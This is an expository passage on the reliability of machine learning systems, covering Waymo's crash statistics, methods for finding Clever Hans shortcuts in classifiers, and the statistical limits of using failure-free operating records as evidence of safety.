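Waymo's main evidence for the safety of its cars is a comparison with human drivers. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. In December 2025 it also said they had about one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, Axios reports.

The method compares the cars' crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. The result depends heavily on that benchmark, which has to come from similar roads, since a mile in a busy city centre is riskier than one on a quiet road. It also has to allow for minor human crashes that never reach official records. Waymo chose the benchmark and did the calculation, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

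Outside evidence partly supports the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyses federal data and finds that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars. This finding doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers. But a 95% reduction in serious crashes is so large that the benchmark would have to be badly wrong for the cars to be no safer than people.

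A better criticism is that the average mostly reflects the kinds of driving the cars have done most. They drove their first 100 million miles before paying passengers could ride on freeways. The overall figure therefore can't show how safe the cars are on freeways, let alone around a freeway closure.

It also leaves out most of the incidents described here. No one was injured when the cars passed the school buses, drove into the San Antonio flood or entered the closed lanes, so none of these events counts as a serious crash. If Waymo's cars had done these things ten times as often, still without injuring anyone, the result would have been the same.

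Even without such luck, the effect on the average would be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 4 injury crashes per million miles and never enter closed lanes, while a driverless car has 0.7 per million miles in ordinary driving. The driverless car also comes across 10 closed lanes per million miles, and 1 in 100 entries into a closed lane leads to an injury crash.

| Driver | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction compared with people |
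|---|---|---|
| People | 4.00 | |
| Driverless car that never enters a closed lane | 0.70 | 82.5% |
| Driverless car that enters one closed lane in ten | 0.71 | 82.3% |
| Driverless car that enters every closed lane | 0.80 | 80.0% |

The car in the last row always fails in a situation that people in the example always handle correctly, yet it is still far safer overall. Most human crashes happen in ordinary driving, when somebody is tired, drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, so a system that avoids those crashes can make a few bizarre mistakes and still be much safer than people. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an average driver for a trip across town could reasonably choose the Waymo.

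A construction worker has more reason to care about the bottom row. The average spreads the risk over all the miles driven, but the people in a closed lane or getting off a school bus bear the extra risk from these faults. Counting crashes also treats a crash that injures one passenger the same as one that kills several workers.

Mistakes by driverless cars also tend to come in clusters, because the cars run the same software. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably still get it right. But seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day, and five did so in Phoenix on another. Including the three on 9 November, at least 15 of the 24 reported incidents happened on three days. Shared software lets a company correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. It can also spread a mistake to a whole fleet, as happened in August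 2025 with a release that changed how the cars passed school buses.

Whether a person would have done better depends on the case. The drivers on East Oltorf Street did no better than the Waymo car, and the company may be right that its updated cars pass fewer school buses illegally than people do. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo presented the car's braking before the impact as a safety benefit. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time, which can't be determined from an average over millions of miles.

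California's regulator banned the cars from freeways but let them keep driving on city streets, which took account of both their good average record and the bad incidents.

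## Looking for hidden cues before release

Many of the faults described so far came to light only after developers had published a system or put it to use. Stress tests and trained opponents can reveal some faults earlier. Researchers can also work out which cues a finished model relies on and look for any that shouldn't matter. They have found shortcuts this way that years of accuracy tests had missed, but they know very little about how many remain.

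### The horse classifier

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that recognise its 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics for small patches of a picture and combines them using learned weights. The two were about equally good at picking out horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

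To find out what each classifier relied on, the researchers made heatmaps, which colour every pixel by how much it contributed to the score for "horse". Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and passes it back through the layers. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

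Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. Suppose a tiny network gives a picture a horse score of 10, of which 8 came from unit A and 2 from unit B. Unit A got three quarters of its input from pixel 1 and a quarter from pixel 2, so pixel 1 receives 6 and pixel 2 receives 2. Unit B got equal input from pixels 2 and 3, so they receive 1 each. The totals for the three pixels are 6, 3 and 1, which add up to the original 10, and pixel 1 mattered most. Shares can also be negative, when part of a picture counts against the answer.

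The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's heatmaps often highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website.

A heatmap only suggests that a cue matters, so the researchers checked by editing some pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it "horse".

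The same classifier recognised boats by the water below them. It treated the boats themselves as evidence against the label "boat", because they covered some of the water.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps and at the average heatmap for each class. That takes a lot of time, and a person may overlook a cue that appears in only a few pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a partly automatic method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

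1. Make a heatmap for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
5. Have a person look at the groups.

The fourth step uses a matrix whose simplest form is $L = D - W$, where $W$ records which heatmaps are linked and $D$ records how many links each one has. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of completely separate groups. Groups with a few links between them give eigenvalues slightly above zero, so when the eigenvalues are listed in increasing order, the number before the first sudden jump is roughly the number of groups.

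For the older classifier, the horse pictures formed four groups. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another they highlighted the hurdles at riding competitions. In the other two, they highlighted the tag. One of these groups contained upright pictures and the other contained wide ones.

The researchers already knew about the tag, so this was mainly a check that the method worked. More impressively, the method found a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two. A small group of its heatmaps for aeroplanes highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so the software filled out non-square pictures by copying the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes, this usually added plain strips of sky, and the network had learned to treat plain strips as a sign of an aeroplane.

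The aeroplane score fell sharply when the strips were filled with random noise instead. Sky-blue strips raised the score in pictures without aeroplanes. The network didn't depend mainly on the strips, but people who had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed them.

### Models trained without labels

Many image encoders learn without labels, for example by matching pictures to their captions or by recognising two crops of the same picture. A shortcut in one encoder can end up in every classifier that developers build on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, adapted heatmaps to these encoders by asking which pairs of features, one from each of two pictures, make the encoder treat the pictures as similar. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.)

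They first built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, using the same two public sources as the first dataset of DeGrave and colleagues. The detector averaged 88.6% accuracy across the two diagnoses. It was right about every X-ray from the National Institutes of Health, but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from the other collection. The heatmaps showed that PubMedCLIP treated COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because they had writing on them. Unlike the breakdown of accuracy by source, the heatmaps didn't require knowing where each X-ray came from.

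The researchers then used the heatmaps to predict what would make other systems fail, and tested the predictions.

| System | Cue suggested by the heatmaps | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | Lettering in logos | Added a logo to every picture | Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% |
| SimCLR, types of fish | People holding the fish or nearby | Kept only pictures with people | Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% |
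| Barlow Twins, types of fish | People holding the fish or nearby | Kept only pictures with people | Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% |
| Detector of factory defects | Fine grain in the image | Resized pictures with a smoother method | Missed defects rose from 4% to 26% |

The defect detector compares a photograph of a product with photographs of defect-free products, and raises an alarm if the pixels differ too much. Heatmaps of its score mostly covered the real defects, but some of the score came from the background. Splitting the score by level of detail showed that this part came from fine grain. A factory could improve its images by switching to a smoother resizing method, but this removes the grain, so every product looks closer to normal and more defects get through.

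Kauffmann and colleagues describe their study as the first to show that such effects are widespread in models trained without labels. That seems right for encoders, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found the effects in every anomaly detector it examined. They differed from detector to detector, and combining several detectors reduced them.

### When nobody suspects the cue

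In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether any careful developer with a heatmap tool could find a shortcut, as these successes might suggest. They planted cues in training images, including X-rays of hands and knees. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each linked to one class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty.

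To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as having the shortcut if more than 85% of these images moved to the class linked to the cue, and as normal if no cue moved 10% or more.

The study covered three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, tests of whether a model responds to a concept the user has defined, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer. Heatmaps and concept tests could detect a cue when the user knew about it and it was easy to see. They did worse with the blur. Heatmaps could also give false alarms by highlighting a cue in a model that didn't rely on it.

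To simulate an unknown cue, the researchers compared explanations from the two kinds of model on images without the cue. None of the methods reliably distinguished the models. This test is harder than what many developers would face, because a cue in the training data usually also appears in held-out images. For example, anyone who looked at enough horse pictures would have seen the tag.

The results with people are harder to dismiss. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a dog breed classifier. Each person rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. Some saw explanations and others saw only the model's answers, and the researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned. Among those who had been warned, only the concept test helped, and only when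 the cues were visible.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it, then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it. On simple drawings, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time using heatmaps and 80% to 89% using lists of influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. When the cue was a small square in the corner, the classifier was 84% accurate using heatmaps even for drawings without the square, as long as they belonged to the class linked to it.

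This is good evidence that people don't use all the information in a heatmap. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted shortcut and 70 without it, while a developer checking one new model for an unknown cue has no such examples to learn from.

### Searching without a named suspect

Developers can look for hidden cues without suspecting a particular one by sorting a model's errors into groups. In the cow example, a developer who looked at the errors together would probably notice the mismatched backgrounds. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes an existing tool, DOMINO, that finds groups of similar errors and describes each group. Another method, Just Train Twice, uses the errors without describing them. Developers first train a weak model, then give the examples it gets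 wrong more weight when training the final model, on the assumption that those examples belong to neglected groups.

Both methods rely on the model making errors. If a cue matches the label in every image, as in the first COVID-19 datasets, a model that uses the cue gets nearly every held-out image right, leaving almost no errors to sort.

Bolaños and colleagues search for recurring cues instead of errors. They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds. For each sound, they made one dataset in which it always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter, and another in which the second sound never occurred. They counted a classifier as having learned a shortcut if it did significantly worse without the second sound.

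The search masks different tenth-of-a-second segments of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's output. It keeps the 10% that affect the output most and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what is left, and a language model looks for sounds that recur across 30 recordings. A sound goes on the final list only if at least three of the six models reported it.

The recall in the table is the average of two shares, the target recordings and the other recordings that the classifier got right.

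| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Sounds on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

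The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the search named three of them. It missed the wind, although someone who listened to the "continuous sound" might have worked it out. It never named the second sound for a classifier that hadn't learned to rely on it. This is promising, but with only four shortcuts, the 95% confidence interval for the share found runs from about 19% to 99%.

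"No false alarms" also has a narrow meaning here. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the list included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The language models probably mistook loud clapping for an explosion, and the beeps may have been scraps of music. Most of the recordings did contain crowd noise, which Bolaños and colleagues count as an unplanned discovery. But they didn't test whether removing it changed the classifier's answers, so it isn't confirmed that the classifier relies on it. A developer who didn't know the right answer would have to investigate all three.

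### Editing the suspect out

UNMASK, a method for text, includes the missing test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) applied it to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the standard training data, the odds that a pair of sentences is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A classifier could therefore use "never" as a shortcut, but it might not.

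The method works as follows.

1. A language model reads training sentences without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that checks whether a sentence contains it.
2. Statistical tests pick out the patterns linked to a label, and a separate part of the data has to confirm each link.
3. A language model removes the pattern from some examples with as few changes as possible, and another checks that the right answer is still the same.
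4. If removing the pattern significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the linked label, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of ten suspected shortcuts in a classifier called BERT, but only six in another called RoBERTa. The patterns that led BERT to predict contradictions didn't affect RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. So a developer can't find a model's shortcuts by searching the data alone. The researchers confirmed no shortcuts in classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative.

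Nobody had planted these patterns, so the test is more realistic than the audio study. But the main ones, such as negative words and words shared by both sentences, were already well known to researchers. The language model that proposed them may well have been trained on text describing them, and it would not have that advantage with a hospital's private records.

Searching the data can still identify possible hidden cues before anyone trains a model. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched 19 public datasets of encrypted internet traffic, which developers use to train systems that detect malware or identify apps. Their tool, BiasSeeker, measures how much each field in a data packet reveals about the label, after allowing for chance. Experts then judge whether the highest-scoring fields have a real connection to the task. An internet address, for example, may identify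 an app perfectly in one laboratory's recordings but be useless on another network.

The study treats a strong link to the label as necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut. A strong link isn't always necessary, though, because two fields can together predict a label that neither predicts alone. The approach also needs data with named fields, which X-ray pixels lack.

### Correcting a shortcut

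Once developers know the cue, they can sort the training examples into groups by cue and label, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. One method, group distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model to do as well as possible on its worst group:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R_g(f)$$

Here $R_g(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on group $g$. Deep feature reweighting needs less compute because it retrains only the last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's patterns to form the groups, which raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test designed to make the shared-words shortcut fail. On a dataset of toxic comments, their automatic groups gave 70.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as groups labelled by hand.

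Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods for images under harder conditions, with little data and a cue that almost always matched the label. They ran each method that needs groups once with the true groups and once with groups found by SpRAy.

Methods based on explanations generally did better than the two above. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It creates slightly altered images that change the model's answer and adds them to the training data to break the link between cue and label. But SpRAy struggled to find the groups when the cue was complicated or when it matched the label in nearly all images.

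Choosing between corrected models was also difficult. The validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images, so hardly any of them could be used to check whether a correction had worked. If only three validation images show a cow on sand, one lucky guess changes the measured accuracy on that group by 33 percentage points. Many earlier studies avoided this problem by using validation data with plenty of such images, which a hospital studying a rare disease with a single scanner is unlikely to have.

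### Planted and unplanted shortcuts

Delzer and Bender, Adebayo and colleagues, and Cardozo and colleagues all planted their shortcuts, while Bolaños and colleagues created theirs by choosing which recordings to use. They did this because researchers can't calculate what share of shortcuts a method finds without knowing how many there are, and nobody knows that for ordinary data.

But a planted cue tends to be easier to find than an accidental one. Researchers chose it, so it usually has a name, and they often make it strong enough that the model is sure to learn it. The race cue in X-rays has no known name and no single location. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset contains ten shortcuts like the planted ones, of which a method finds 75%, and ten diffuse ones, of which it finds 5%. The method will score 75% on a benchmark of planted shortcuts but find only eight of the 20 shortcuts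 in the dataset, or 40%. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists more complex shortcuts and those outside image classification among the field's open problems.

Nobody planted the copyright tag, the strips of sky or the grain in the factory images, so these tools can find accidental shortcuts. But those cases don't show how often the tools succeed, because nobody knows what other shortcuts the same models had learned. Even a search that found every cue would let some faults through, because some cues look reasonable, as antibiotic orders did in the original Epic Sepsis Model.

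Researchers could better estimate how often these searches succeed by recording every suspected cue they find before a system's release and later comparing the list with the faults that appeared in use, but none of these studies did that.

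## What a record of correct outputs can prove

Developers can't yet tell whether a search has found all of a system's hidden cues, so the case for relying on a system often depends mainly on its record. A system that has been right thousands of times will probably be right next time. Statisticians can calculate fairly exactly how much such a record proves, and it proves less about rare and serious failures than most people would expect.

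### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails with the same probability $p$ on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If a tester sees no failures, a high value of $p$ is hard to believe. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that would give such a clean record only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

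The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A driverless car that handles 300 school buses correctly has therefore shown only that it fails with fewer than about 1% of them. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, it would have to handle about 3,000 without a mistake.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

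The test of driving 275 million miles without causing a death is also hard for a safe car to pass. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so it has a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If the car causes one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

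Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if the cars' death rate were about the same as the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for the simpler test.

A big enough fleet can cover these distances, and Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. But a fleet that big is already in service, so its record comes too late to help decide whether to release the cars.

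### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, which adds to the risk.

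Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. They allowed the software a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The table shows how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure.

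| Copies tested at once | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One possible way round this is to extrapolate the trend in failures, since a program fails less often as programmers find and fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. One failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% by the sixth bug. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

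Littlewood and Strigini explain why further testing brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. When the average time between failures in one military control system reached 289 time units, testers had run the program for 22 times that long. When the average reached 1,054 units, they had run it for 70 times that long.

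Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and each one takes only a fraction of a second to run, testers can complete a huge number of trials quickly. An X-ray classifier is a bit like this, since a computer can process thousands of images in an hour. But testers also need the right answer for each trial, and for X-rays, establishing it is usually the slow part.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

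The 3/n bound gives a limit on the failure rate, but users would usually rather know the chance that the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate) and updates it as evidence comes in.

Let $\lambda$ be the number of failures per hour. The chance of running for $t_0$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Suppose the observer starts with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the updated probabilities follow the curve $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. To get the chance of surviving another $t$ hours, average $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that curve:

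$$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ more hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability of no failure is one half, however long $t_0$ is. A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000, but only a one in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000. Someone who wants a 95% chance of no failure can rely on it for only about 53 more hours, a nineteenth of the time it has already run.

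A flat prior is unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini admit, because it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as no less likely than a rate between zero and one. They therefore also tried a more sensible prior, and asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance, so the 1,000 hours of testing added only four percentage points.

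A developer's past successes provide little of that confidence. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the same kind of calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next system will succeed, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far too high for an aircraft.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few engineers could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. They might defend a simpler claim, such as "we are 90% confident that this car meets its design target". Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a partial belief like this and uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the least favourable conclusion.

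Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the death rate per mile is no higher than a target $\varepsilon$. The assessor wants to show that the rate is no higher than some less demanding value $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the lowest confidence consistent with the stated belief is

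$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In this worst case, a car that meets the target only just meets it, and one that misses it is only very slightly worse than $p$. A bad car so close to acceptable is the hardest kind to detect, because it can go a long way without killing anyone.

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ to a hundredth of it. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets this target, the initial odds are 9 to 1. A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The classical answer of 275 million miles lies between the two.

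A strong prior belief therefore greatly reduces the driving needed, but the conclusion is only as reliable as that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could be based on a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods because it doesn't use machine learning. The method also can't support a claim that the car is safer than the target, however far it drives.

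Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use the same approach in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* to decide how quickly a vehicle fleet can grow. If an assessor is 92% confident that a vehicle's design has no dangerous faults, then after any period without a mishap, the fleet has at least about a 95% chance of completing five times as much operation without one. If the company adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet completes that much operation sooner, so a year without mishaps supports about another year and a half.

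With a flat prior, the same 95% chance covered only a future period one-nineteenth as long as the past operation. The record is the same in both cases, and only the assessor's prior belief differs. Bishop and colleagues think such a belief is plausible for simple vehicles in places like mines and factories, but not for cars on public roads. Even in mines and factories, a single mishap would show that the belief was wrong.

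### Testing the assumptions

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble future use. Bishop and colleagues give the example of testing a car in summer and using the results to predict how it will do in winter. A long record can also contain very little evidence about a rare situation. If the situation makes up a share $q$ of the trials, then $n$ clean trials include only about $qn$ examples of it, and the limit on the failure rate in that situation is

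$$\frac{3}{qn}$$

A million trials without a failure put a self-driving car's overall failure rate below three in a million. But if one trial in 10,000 involves a closed lane, the record contains only about 100 closed lanes, and the car could still fail at up to 3% of them. If a situation comes up once in a million trials, the record provides practically no evidence about it. KataGo's millions of games against itself were weak evidence about how it would handle large loops of stones, because such loops rarely came up.

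The calculations also assume that trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. Suppose a camera trap takes ten nearly identical photographs of each passing animal, and a classifier gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. A thousand correct photographs then count as only 100 independent trials, which raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 3%. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) are more cautious about assuming it for software that makes many decisions during a single trip, because one decision often leads into the next. Waymo's freeway incidents, for example, came in clusters.

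Assessors can allow for some dependence between trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure can make another failure on the next trial more or less likely. The assessor states how confident they are in each possibility.

A clean record can also hide failures that nobody noticed. If people catch only a share $d$ of failures, a clean record limits the rate of noticed failures to $3/n$, but the true rate could be as high as $3/(dn)$. When staff catch one error in ten, the real limit is ten times the apparent one. This is a serious problem in medicine, where a patient with unrecognised sepsis may be recorded as a correct negative.

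It can be hard even to tell whether a particular output was a failure. Salako and Muhammad discuss a safety monitor that checks a car's planned movements and intervenes when it classifies them as dangerous. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. To find out, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise, and the simulation may be wrong. Many logs also record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative.

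Finally, the system has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only direct way to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time. Strictly, then, each update sets $n$ back to zero. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and gets new software every month never has more than about nine million miles on one version. That is enough to show only that the death rate is below about 34 per 100 million miles, or about 30 times the human rate.

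### Carrying evidence to a new version or city

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to use a car's old record as evidence about an updated version without treating it as the new version's own. The assessor states a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one, then uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how many more miles the new version needs. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Discarding the old record after every update seems too strict, because most updates change little and developers usually have some reason to think they are improvements. But an update can also make a car worse, as Waymo found when its August 2025 release made cars drive past school buses, so relying on the old record alone is too lenient.

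In one example, the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, even though the old one's record counts in its favour. This is because the assessor had a strong independent reason to trust the old version (the 90% confidence in its design target), but has only the comparison with the old version as a reason to trust the new one.

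Driving the old version further doesn't always help either. Up to a point, it adds to the evidence that both versions are safe. But a very long clean record suggests that the old version is exceptionally safe, which makes it more likely that the new one is worse by comparison. In the example with 20% doubt, the number of miles the new version needs eventually starts to rise as the old version's record grows.

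*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that it fails in no more than one in 1,000 in summer. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car meets that target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%.

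In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The winter scenarios count for this little even though the change in season probably made driving easier.

These methods make clear how much depends on $\phi$, but they can't provide its value. Weather records can reasonably be used to compare two seasons. It is much harder to justify 99% confidence that a retrained neural network is no worse than the previous version, since even copies with the same test score can behave differently in use.

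### Does reliance require an explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify relying on a system that nobody can explain. Alex John London, who made the comparison with aspirin, thinks it can be enough, at least in medicine. He argues that medical theories are often less reliable than the results of careful tests. For example, surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from breast cancer patients because they accepted a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong.

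London also interprets the pneumonia network differently from the researchers who set it aside, arguing that its prediction that asthmatic patients were less likely to die under ordinary care was correct, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. London therefore wants regulators to limit each system to the specific task developers have tested it on, and developers to compare it with ordinary care in trials before hospitals adopt it.

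Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related position, computational reliabilism, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Reliabilism, an older theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can know what they see without knowing how their eyes work. Durán and Jongsma extend this to algorithms, arguing that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's output if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable. This evidence can include formal checks, tests of robustness, expert knowledge and a history of successes and failures. They don't think this is enough to justify acting on the output, because that decision also depends on what the patient wants and what is at stake.

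Critics reply that a record covers only conditions like those in which it was collected. The problem isn't only practical, because the same system can be described as carrying out many different processes, some more reliable than others. The pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from two hospitals can be described as reading X-rays from those hospitals or as reading X-rays from Indiana, and it did much better at the first. A doctor elsewhere needs to know which description fits their own case, but can't work that out from the record.

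A reliabilist can answer that robustness tests are part of the evidence, so a developer should have tested the classifier elsewhere. That seems right, but testers can't vary everything, so they have to choose what to change. Zech and colleagues had reason to test the network on data from new hospitals because they suspected that it recognised the old ones. Even a rough account of how a system works therefore helps in deciding how far its record extends.

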